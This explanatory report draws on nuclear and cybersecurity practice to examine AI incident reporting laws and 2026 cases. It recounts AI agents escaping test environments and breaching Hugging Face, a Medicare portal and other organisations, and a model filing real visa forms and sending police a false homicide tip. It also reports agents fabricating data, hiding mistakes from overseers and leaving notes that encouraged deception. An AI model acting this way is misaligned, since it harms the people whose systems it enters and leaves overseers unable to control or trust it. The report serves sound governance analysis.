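# Lessons from Nuclear and Cybersecurity Incident Sharing for AI Incident Reporting

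## What is incident sharing, and why compare AI with nuclear power and cybersecurity?

Incident sharing means passing on what was learned from a failure to others who could suffer the same one. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear operators and software makers all do it in some form, usually alongside incident reporting, which means formally notifying a designated authority of an event. Both practices are useful because serious failures are rare at any single organisation, so none learns much from its own record alone, and because the same weakness may exist in dozens of similar plants or millions of copies of one program.

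AI developers came to incident sharing late. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), Sean McGregor describes starting work in late 2018 on what became the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and using aviation and nuclear power as models. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) suggested looking for lessons in nuclear power and cybersecurity. The 2026 incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) made that suggestion more urgent.

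### Flaws, near misses and incidents

A switch on an elevator's doors keeps the motor from starting until they are shut. If the switch's contacts have worn down, the elevator has a flaw, a weakness that could lead to harm, whether or not it ever does. One morning the worn switch signals that the doors are shut when they are open, and only a second, independent switch keeps the car from moving. This is a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not. A month later the second switch sticks too, the car rises with its doors open, and a passenger who is stepping out breaks an ankle. This is an incident, an event in which a system caused harm or broke a limit set to prevent harm. It would be an incident even if the car were empty, because the elevator would still have moved with its doors open, which the switches are meant to prevent.

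AI failures go through the same stages. An office assistant built on a language model has a flaw if it sometimes treats text in an incoming email as an instruction from its user. It is a near miss if the assistant drafts a reply containing customers' bank details and a clerk notices before it is sent, and an incident if the reply is sent. This flaw is also what security engineers call a vulnerability, a software weakness that an attacker could exploit, because an outsider could plant such an instruction on purpose. Other AI flaws can cause harm without an attacker, as when a medical chatbot gets children's doses wrong.

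Definitions of "incident" vary across the field. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents and use "harm event" only when harm occurred. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for potential danger. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) describes how the AI Incident Database, two years after its public launch, had a backlog of submissions that did not meet its criteria for an incident. The database created a separate category, the "issue", which serves as notice that an incident is likely unless those who deploy the system act. Some of these differences are only vocabulary, but once a definition enters a law, it determines who must report what. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in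 AI Incident Governance*, point out that the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has happened, while California's SB 53 also covers certain deceptive behaviour by a model that has not yet harmed anyone.

### Reporting, sharing and disclosure

After the accident, the manager of the apartment building has several parties to tell, for different reasons.

| | Incident reporting | Incident sharing | Public disclosure |
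|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | One way, from the organisation to an authority | Back and forth among those who face the same risk | From the organisation, or whoever found the problem, to everyone |
| Timing | After a qualifying event, within a fixed period | Continuous, often before anyone comes to harm | When the public can use the information; for software, usually after a fix or a deadline |
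| Purpose | Oversight | Prevention elsewhere | Letting people protect themselves and judge the organisation |
| The elevator | The manager notifies the city's inspector | The manager warns owners of the same model, who check their switches | The manager posts a notice in the lobby |

The contrast between the first two columns follows NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides from a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They describe the sharing programme of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models), which takes no part in mandatory reporting. The slides list several pitfalls, including a sharing arrangement that accidentally triggers reporting duties. If every informal warning to a competitor might count as a formal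 notice to the state, company lawyers will want to read the warnings first, and companies will send fewer of them.

People can also do one of these well and the others badly. The inspector may file the manager's report and never contact the building across the street. The owners may warn one another for years while the city does not know that a popular model of elevator is dangerous.

Publicly disclosing a software vulnerability also informs attackers, whereas a notice about the elevator's worn switch can go up in the lobby at once because knowing about the switch helps nobody to break it. Security researchers therefore commonly give the software's maker a limited period to respond before they go public, as Brundage and colleagues note. This practice is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

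### Learning and accountability

An incident reporting system can help people prevent future failures or hold someone responsible for past ones. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), an influential American report on medical error, describes these two aims as compatible in concept but hard to satisfy together in practice.

Incident reporting systems built for accountability and those built for learning need different events. Accountability systems concentrate on deaths and serious injuries, which justify a penalty and are hard to conceal. For learning, near misses are more useful because there are so many more of them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety events had done no harm, and fewer than 1% had done major harm. Accountability also requires a recipient with the power to investigate and fine, a named reporter, and some publicity. Learning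 depends on candour, and people are more candid when the recipient cannot punish them and a court cannot obtain their reports.

Suppose the city's inspector fines the building for every report. The manager will still report the broken ankle, since the ambulance crew already knows about it, but will keep quiet about the morning when only the second switch worked. Reporting that morning's failure would have given the building a chance to replace both switches before anyone was hurt by them. Wei and Heim, who compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, find that few systems serve both aims for this reason.

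The Institute of Medicine recommended separate mandatory and voluntary reporting systems. The mandatory system would cover serious harm and have its results published. The voluntary ones would cover near misses and minor harm, with legal protection for what people submit. American aviation has a version of this split. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but NASA, which has no power over them, runs the confidential system through which pilots and others report safety problems. According to Wei and Heim, that system has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975.

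Many American states ran mandatory reporting for hospitals in the 1990s, which offers a partial test of the theory that punishment crowds out learning. The Institute of Medicine interviewed officials in 13 states and found that few states combined the reports to look for trends or passed warnings on to other hospitals. Colorado's programme received only 17 reports in its first two years. Both findings fit the theory, but the officials mostly blamed a lack of money and inconsistent data, and a decade later Colorado was receiving more than 1,000 reports a year. A well-funded mandatory system might have taught hospitals much more.

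Accountability also has benefits that a blameless system cannot provide. Compulsory reporting gives the public some assurance that someone will investigate the worst cases. It also obliges every hospital to spend something on safety, so that careful hospitals are not at a financial disadvantage. This second benefit matters in any industry where firms compete on speed.

For AI, the choice between these aims is still open. Sidhu and colleagues list the purpose of incident reports among the field's unsolved problems and show how a report's content depends on it. If a report only has to flag an event for investigators, it can simply state the product, the version and what went wrong. If analysts must find causes from the reports, they need technical documentation of the model and its data, and companies keep much of that confidential.

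### The 2020 proposal and the problem it ran into

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a paper by 59 authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, examined how outsiders could check what AI developers say about their own systems. Sharing incidents was one of its ten recommendations. The paper argued that developers have good reason to publicise their successes, so regulators and users get a skewed picture of the risks unless failures also become public.

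Brundage and colleagues defined an AI incident broadly, as undesired or unexpected behaviour that causes or could cause harm. They then listed what developers would need before they shared incidents that were not already public, including a secure database, researchers to look for patterns in it, and a neutral third party to collect accounts under a non-disclosure agreement and remove the names. They suggested that future work could identify lessons from fields where incident sharing is more mature, "such as the nuclear and cybersecurity industries", but did not attempt the comparison themselves. They hoped that experience and research would, over time, produce a body of knowledge about the types of AI incident, the processes for reporting them and the costs of sharing them, and that governments could draw on it if they came to require or encourage reporting.

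The main obstacle to incident sharing is that the organisation that shares an incident suffers the harm, such as bad publicity, while everyone else gets the benefit. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) called this a classic collective-action problem, in which each party does best by holding back, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

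Suppose five developers each know of one incident that would be useful to the others. A developer that publishes its incident loses 3 units, and each of the other four gains 1. If all five publish, each gains 4 and loses 3, ending 1 ahead. A developer that stays silent while the others publish ends 4 ahead. If all stay silent, everyone gets 0. Whatever the others do, each developer is better off by 3 if it stays silent, so five self-interested developers all end at 0. More generally, with *n* developers, a loss *c* to the publisher and a benefit *b* to each recipient, developers are better off if all of them share than if none do whenever (*n* − 1)*b* is greater than *c*, but each can still avoid losing *c* by staying silent.

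The example also shows what could change the outcome. Anonymity lowers *c*. A legal duty to share, with a penalty larger than *c*, makes silence the worse choice. A club that passes warnings only to members who contribute denies a silent developer the 4 it gained without sharing. Avin and colleagues proposed the first two, suggesting that incident sharing could become a regulatory requirement and that, until then, developers could disclose anonymously to a trusted third party. They also observed that developers are especially reluctant to share when they cannot rely on competitors to disclose similar incidents. This suggests that *c* falls as more companies share, because a company looks worse than its rivals when it alone admits a failure.

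### Why these two fields

Many writers on AI incidents prefer aviation as a model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI systems once they are in use, treats it as the most informative precedent for incident reporting. Wei and Heim are less sure that it transfers. Aviation's voluntary programmes depend on labour unions and cooperation between companies, while AI companies compete fiercely and have almost no unions. Harm from a general-purpose AI system can also occur in any industry that uses it.

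Nuclear power and cybersecurity are useful together because they differ in almost every respect that affects reporting. Nuclear power has a small number of operators, all known to the regulator, and each needs a government licence to run its plant. They most fear a physical accident, and a warning about a faulty valve does not make valves more likely to fail. Cybersecurity has an enormous number of software makers, users and independent researchers, most of whom need no licence. The code changes constantly, and adversaries also read the warnings and can use them to find flaws to exploit. Wei and Heim describe nuclear reporting as centralised in a few agencies, while a 2023 count found 22 US federal agencies with at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cyber incidents.

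Frontier AI resembles both industries. Few companies train the most capable models, just as few run reactors, but a very large number of businesses build products on those models. McGregor advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, arguing that they have long coordinated information about vulnerabilities without much resistance, whereas a government record of harms puts companies at risk of lawsuits. That is a sensible place to start, but it would leave out failures that involve no attacker, for which nuclear power is the better guide.

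The comparison doesn't require AI to closely resemble a reactor. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them about arms races, treaties and international agencies. Domestic safety regulation is a newer theme, and Hatz cites only one work on lessons from incident reporting, Ortega (2025). The usual objections to the analogy are that AI is software, that it changes much faster than nuclear technology, and that private companies have led its development. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that it is still useful to learn why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

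Cybersecurity is also an imperfect guide for AI, because its schedule for coordinated disclosure assumes that a fix will come. A software maker can often close a vulnerability with a patch, but AI safety failures are probabilistic, as Wei and Heim note, and harder to fix in the model itself. The same request may produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts, and retraining may only make that answer rarer.

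## What must AI developers report today, and what did the incidents of 2026 show?

California and the European Union already require frontier developers to report certain failures of their AI systems, and New York and Illinois will do so from the start of 2027. The first serious cases under these rules came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from test environments and broke into real organisations' computers. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, the public learned of such incidents only from independent research and from announcements by developers, victims and government evaluators, not from mandatory reports.

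### What the laws require

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Reporting duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | Essentially the same | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same emergencies | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
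| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, an authority such as the police | Department of Financial Services; in an emergency, an authority such as the police | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests, but the state may pass reports to other parts of government | The department may pass reports on | The AI Office must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
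| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois's SB 315 also has a 72-hour deadline and takes effect at the same time as New York's law. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, describe the definitions in all three state laws as essentially the same. In California's version, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

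- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single event will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

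A developer has to report only deception by its model unless someone is hurt or the damage is enormous. An elevator law written like SB 53 would not have required a report on the elevator with the worn switches until a passenger broke an ankle.

The 24-hour deadline does not expand the set of events that developers must report. It applies to a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York, so the event must first meet the definition above. A dangerous malfunction that has not yet hurt anyone will usually not meet that definition.

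California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report incidents but provides for very little sharing of those reports with other developers. A report must give the date and nature of the incident and state whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, according to an earlier summary by the same law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). That is enough to alert an investigator but not enough to tell another developer which safeguard failed. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, officials may send the report only to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Other developers will see only an annual summary, starting in 2027, that combines the reports and removes the companies' names.

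California's Office of Emergency Services must accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers, according to the bill text hosted by the law firm Sidley. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. The state might learn about a dangerous model from these summaries before an incident, but they contain a company's forecasts rather than a record of what went wrong.

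Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendments aligned several definitions with California's but kept New York's much shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. A developer that learns more after its first report may file an amended one. This makes the deadline more workable, because the developer can report an incident before fully understanding it.

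The EU's definition is broader in some ways. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Reporting deadlines for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models come from the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has not. The Act itself sets no fixed deadline for these developers. A developer that follows the code sends a first report within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

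The code also calls for a root-cause analysis, which traces an event to the conditions that, if removed, would prevent it from happening again. A European report could therefore be much more useful for learning than a Californian one. But neither the Act nor the code requires the developer to share the analysis with its competitors, and GovAI points out that the EU system doesn't require an independent investigation.

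### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish and download AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models when they escaped their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI did not notice the breach and learned of it from Hugging Face several weeks later, according to Wheatley (2026) in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*. If the breach happened in July, the delay was at most about three weeks, because OpenAI had announced the breach publicly by 21 July.

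OpenAI then did more than American law required by publishing a technical report and letting METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigate. METR published its investigation in August. GovAI says that voluntary investigations of this kind have produced concrete lessons for building safer systems, but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

California officials said that the breach fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report. SB 53's definition shows why they could conclude this. The breach did not kill or injure anyone, and a break-in at one company is far smaller than a catastrophe that harms 50 people or costs $1 billion. The agents certainly escaped OpenAI's controls, but the remaining clause, on deception, applies only if they did so by deceiving OpenAI in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could also have argued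 that its test was designed to elicit hacking, although not an attack on a real company. An official determined to receive a report might have read the clause more broadly. Fischer and Presta say only that no breakout so far has *clearly* met the bar.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the breach arguably falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, since it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this breach was reportable and that future ones may not be. The code of practice supports the broader reading, because it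 sets a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. A company that has not signed the code could still rely on the narrower reading.

This uncertainty has already affected reporting. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about a separate security incident known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. A regulator that hears about an incident informally can still ask questions, but it does not get the dated, structured account that a formal report would provide.

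In October the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI, about Hugging Face, and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Some news outlets called this an investigation. People who spoke to Bloomberg said formal proceedings could open in December or January.

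OpenAI's notice did not satisfy the AI Office, which judged the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient and wanted more detail, including whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the Office's questions went beyond the incidents to cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Euronews, cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The AI Act obliges developers to assess and reduce risks as well as to report serious incidents, so a developer can report an incident properly and still face a fine for having allowed it.

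To impose such a fine, the Commission would have to overcome a serious legal objection, because the AI Act exempts research and both companies were testing models when the breaches occurred. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts questioned in October whether the Act reaches that far. If their doubts are justified, the law has a large gap, because many control failures will first occur during tests, when developers are still finding out what a new model can do and have often switched off some safeguards.

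### The Medicare portal and the Gemini intrusions

Another OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this but waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. The press had reported the breach by 23 September. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

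The owner of a breached system needs to know quickly so it can fix the vulnerability, look for stolen data and preserve its records. It can do most of this without knowing why the agent misbehaved. The developer has an understandable reason to wait, since an early account may be wrong. New York's amended reports and the EU code's sequence of first, interim and final reports both give the recipient an early warning and the developer time to investigate.

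These arrangements would not necessarily have helped Australia. Developers report to the state's government under an American state law, and to the AI Office in Brussels under the AI Act. Fischer and Presta treat the episode as one sign of a regulatory gap, and part of that gap is that the duty to inform a regulator is separate from any duty to inform the victim. OpenAI could report an attack to the AI Office on the first day without telling the organisation whose computers its agent had entered.

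Google's Gemini model hacked into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The state laws require the developer to report, so an outside laboratory that notices a break-in first has no deadline under them. The developer's deadline may start late unless the laboratory's contract requires it to tell the developer at once.

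### Anthropic's visa forms and false police tip

Anthropic asked a model it was testing to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found and submitted the real form on the State Department's website. It filed one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October and published a report the next day that did not name the affected systems, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised.

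In July, another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the department in early October. Police criticised what they described as a roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that several clocks were running in this case.

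Nearly all the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. California's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and the EU code's starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Even under a strict 72-hour rule, the police would have received the warning only days sooner. The same rule would have made a much larger difference in the Medicare case, where OpenAI had known for a month. A deadline gets a company to report an incident it already knows about, but discovering incidents sooner takes better monitoring.

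Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models in test environments, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that many of the developers' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. That is a guess, but it suggests that the published cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. They are the ones that a victim noticed, a journalist asked about or a company chose to look for.

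Probably no law in the table would have covered the visa forms or the police tip, even if Anthropic had detected them at once. They injured nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. The false homicide tip could have sent armed officers to an innocent person's door, but SB 53's 24-hour rule would not have applied because the tip did not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

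### Voluntary commitments

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, its term for when a model's goals or actions diverge from what people intend. OpenAI also published accounts of six incidents from the previous six months, all involving systems still under development. According to Wheatley, the agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden mistakes from the people overseeing them. In one case, an unfinished version of GPT-5.6 Sol left itself notes that encouraged deception.

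The state laws mostly don't cover these events. None of them needed an injury to qualify, and other developers can read the accounts themselves without waiting for an official summary. OpenAI argued that decisions about how AI should advance must rest on evidence that people outside the frontier companies can examine. A voluntary framework meets that aim only in part, because the company chooses which evidence to publish. Competitors can learn something about how models go wrong from six well-described failures, but no one can tell from them how often models fail.

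The White House took a broader approach with its Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump announced on 29 September. The administration officially uses "super intelligence", or "SI", to mean AI in general, including systems far less capable than what most researchers mean by the phrase. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord and committed to four layers of controls and audits. Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

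If the auditors have access to test records, they could find incidents that a company had overlooked or kept quiet about. How much the public or other developers would learn depends on what the auditors may look at and whom they may tell.

### The federal demand for immediate disclosure

Anthropic's disclosures prompted a sharper response from the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which said on 9 October that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. The task force described this as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, according to Aydogan, but specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's leaders also warned companies they would not tolerate late notice, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility".

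At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the White House AI task force assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to create a process for developers to report incidents. The process is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for the task force to settle how the government should handle AI. Its members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability", among other things, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

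The federal government has told companies that they must report incidents, but no statute yet requires it. Large companies with government contracts and pending regulatory business have good reasons to comply anyway. But the government has not defined a reportable incident or set a deadline, so each company must decide which of its many test failures count and what "immediately" means. Anthropic volunteered cases that it had found late, and the threat to punish delay could make companies more cautious about doing the same.

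Michael's process could eventually affect state reporting too. The RAISE Act lets the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. If the federal process became detailed enough for New York to approve, a company might satisfy both governments with one set of reports. New York could also end up accepting a vague federal standard in place of its own specific one.

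### What the federal guidance asks companies to report

The most detailed American guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA published the day after the task force's meeting. These agencies handle technical standards, signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity, respectively. The guidance sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. It is voluntary, although the task force had called disclosure an obligation a week earlier.

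The last three practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties (practice 8), notifying the government (practice 9) and sharing information publicly (practice 10). Separating these tasks makes sense because the companies failed in different ways in 2026. OpenAI was slow to tell the Australian government that its agent had breached a government system, and Google was slow to tell the public. OpenAI did notify the EU about Hugging Face, but the EU found the information inadequate.

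Several of the earlier practices determine whether a company will have anything useful to report. The agencies advise developers to set incident criteria and severity scores in advance, rehearse their reporting, and create a channel for outsiders to report an agent's behaviour. Hugging Face could have used such a channel. According to Hoefer, the guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report. A developer that deletes its logs after each test could meet a 72-hour deadline and still be unable to explain the incident.

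The guidance also applies to far more events than the state laws do. It covers control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if no one outside is affected. It also provides channels for sharing near misses with the three agencies. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, and the breach of Hugging Face fits the definition even more clearly. As of December 2026, the guidance is the broadest American description of what AI developers should report, but they don't have to follow it.

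## How does a nuclear plant report an event to its regulator?

An American nuclear plant reports most significant events twice to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. It phones within hours and sends a detailed written report within 60 days. Both reports can be required even if nobody is hurt. According to NRC training material, reporting helps the agency respond to emergencies and helps plants apply operating experience, meaning recorded events and the lessons drawn from them.

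### The phone call

In 2024 Millstone, a nuclear plant in Connecticut, notified the NRC that a secondary containment was out of service. A secondary containment is an enclosure around the primary containment, the thick, sealed structure that surrounds the reactor. It catches what leaks through so that filters can clean the air before it escapes. A plant must report losing that protection even if nothing has leaked.

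Section 50.72 of the NRC's regulations sets the deadline for the call. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, the government's online text of the section as of July 2026, gives plants one, four or eight hours:

| Deadline | What the plant must report |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The plant declares an emergency, or its operators deliberately depart from the operating limits in its licence to protect the public |
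| 4 hours | The limits force the plant to start shutting down; the protection system stops a running reactor; emergency cooling water enters the reactor's coolant, or should have; the plant plans a news release or tells another agency about a health, safety or environmental matter |
| 8 hours | A main safety barrier is seriously degraded; the plant is in a condition that its safety analysis does not cover and that makes it significantly less safe; certain safety systems start in response to a real signal; a fault could have prevented the plant from shutting down the reactor, cooling it, containing radioactive material or limiting an accident; a contaminated person goes to hospital; the plant loses much of its emergency monitoring or communications |

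Millstone's notice fits the eight-hour class, because a secondary containment helps to contain radioactive material.

In an emergency, the plant alerts state and local agencies and then immediately calls the NRC. In all but the mildest class of emergency, it must also turn on a data link that sends plant readings to the NRC.

After the first call, and for as long as the event lasts, the plant must immediately report any worsening, the results of its evaluations and whether its countermeasures are working. It must also report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood".

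A plant can call before it is sure that an event qualifies, because it can withdraw the notice later. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*, which estimates the costs of a 2024 plan to cut the number of calls, mentions that plants sometimes do this.

### Why equipment matters more than harm

Most of the triggers in the table are conditions of a barrier or machine, or activations of a safety system. Operators can usually establish these within hours, long before they know the cause. Hardly any of the triggers involve harm to anyone, apart from the one for a contaminated person.

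The rule also accounts for backup equipment. If one of two pumps fails and the other could have done the job, the plant does not have to report the failure as a threat to a safety function. If the NRC regulated elevators, the manager would not have to report the worn door switch by itself, as long as the second switch worked and the manager replaced the worn one within the time the licence allowed. The manager would have to report the morning when only the second switch kept the car from moving, because a safety device had responded to a real danger.

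A plant does not have to report that a safety system started if the start was part of a planned test sequence, but it has to call the regulator if the system starts unexpectedly during the test. A similar exemption for AI would cover agents that attack practice targets a developer has set up for them. It would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not planned it.

### The written report

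The NRC created its present system of written reports, called Licensee Event Reports, in 1983. A plant has 60 days from the discovery of an event to send one, and it must report events up to three years old. According to eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, the report must contain:

- the sequence of events, with dates and approximate times, the state of the plant beforehand, any equipment that was already out of service and contributed, and the safety systems that responded;
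- the cause of each equipment failure or human error, if known, how the plant discovered it, and the manufacturer and model of each component that failed;
- the safety consequences, including what other equipment could have done the same job;
- the corrective actions planned, including those that make a repeat less likely;
- earlier similar events at the same plant that the operator knows of;
- the name and telephone number of someone who can answer questions.

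The account must make sense to readers who know commercial nuclear plants but not the one reporting. Engineers at other plants can therefore follow what happened and use the model number to check whether they have the same part. Another AI developer could not make that kind of check from the brief report that California's SB 53 requires.

Some events require both the call and the written report, while others require only one. A plant must usually write a report but need not phone if it has run outside its operating limits, or if a single cause has disabled two sets of equipment that are supposed to be independent. A planned news release requires only a call.

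Phrases such as "seriously degraded" are open to interpretation, so the NRC publishes a manual on how to apply the rules, *Event Report Guidelines* (NUREG-1022). The manual isn't law, but the NRC accepts reports that follow it. The current revision dates from 2013, and the NRC added a supplement on lost emergency communications in 2014. In 2024, more than 40 years after it began collecting these reports, the agency was still clarifying when a plant has to file one, and it drafted another supplement on degraded and unanalysed conditions. Lawyers are now having similar arguments about what the EU's AI Act means by a "serious incident", with far fewer past cases to draw on.

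The NRC publishes both kinds of report. It posts the phone notices in a regular bulletin, and the *Event Notification Report for July 16, 2026* (2026) lists no events for the preceding day. Its web page *50.73 Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance* collects the written reports that may involve defective parts. The agency cautions there that the information comes from the operator, that the NRC has not confirmed a defect, and that other plants do not have to act on it. Getting plants to use the published information is largely the job of the industry's own exchange body.

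The NRC gets detailed reports even though they are compulsory and public, they name the plant, and the NRC can fine it. The Institute of Medicine's reasoning about hospitals implies that these conditions would discourage candour, leaving reports thin and many events unreported. One likely reason for the detail is that events are hard to conceal. Plant records show whether a pump started, and NRC inspectors work at the site. Operators have more freedom in how they describe human error or bad management, so the reports are probably less reliable on those subjects.

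### How the NRC ranks near misses

Hardly any of these events injure anyone, so the NRC cannot rank them by harm. Instead, it estimates how close each one came to core damage, which occurs when a reactor's fuel overheats enough to be damaged. In 1979 it set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme to do this. Analysts screen the written reports and, for events that look important, calculate a *conditional core damage probability*, which is the probability that the core would have been damaged, given what went wrong. They treat the equipment that failed as failed and give everything else its normal chance of failing.

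A precursor is an event with a conditional core damage probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶). This probability is an estimate of how often the core would be damaged if the same event happened many times. If it is at least one in a thousand (10⁻³), the event is a *significant* precursor. The core was undamaged in nearly all of these events.

Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel still gives off heat, so pumps must keep cooling it. Either of two diesel generators, A and B, can power the pumps. If neither works, a pump driven by the reactor's steam can cool the core for several hours, until the batteries that power its controls run down. Workers must restore power before then.

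In this invented example, a diesel fails with probability 0.02 and the steam pump with probability 0.05. If the steam pump works, workers fail to restore power in time with probability 0.1. If it doesn't, they have much less time, and fail with probability 0.5. Diesel A was already broken when the storm arrived. An *event tree* follows every path from there:

| Diesel B | Steam pump | Power back in time? | Core | Probability |
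|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | 0.98 |
| Fails | Works | Yes | Safe | 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.0171 |
| Fails | Works | No | **Damaged** | 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0019 |
| Fails | Fails | Yes | Safe | 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0005 |
| Fails | Fails | No | **Damaged** | 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0005 |

The two paths that end in damage add up to 0.0024, or 2.4 in a thousand, so this is a significant precursor. If diesel A had been in working order, damage would have required both diesels to fail, with a probability of 0.02 × 0.0024, or about 5 in 100,000. That would still be a precursor, but the broken diesel made damage from the storm 50 times as likely.

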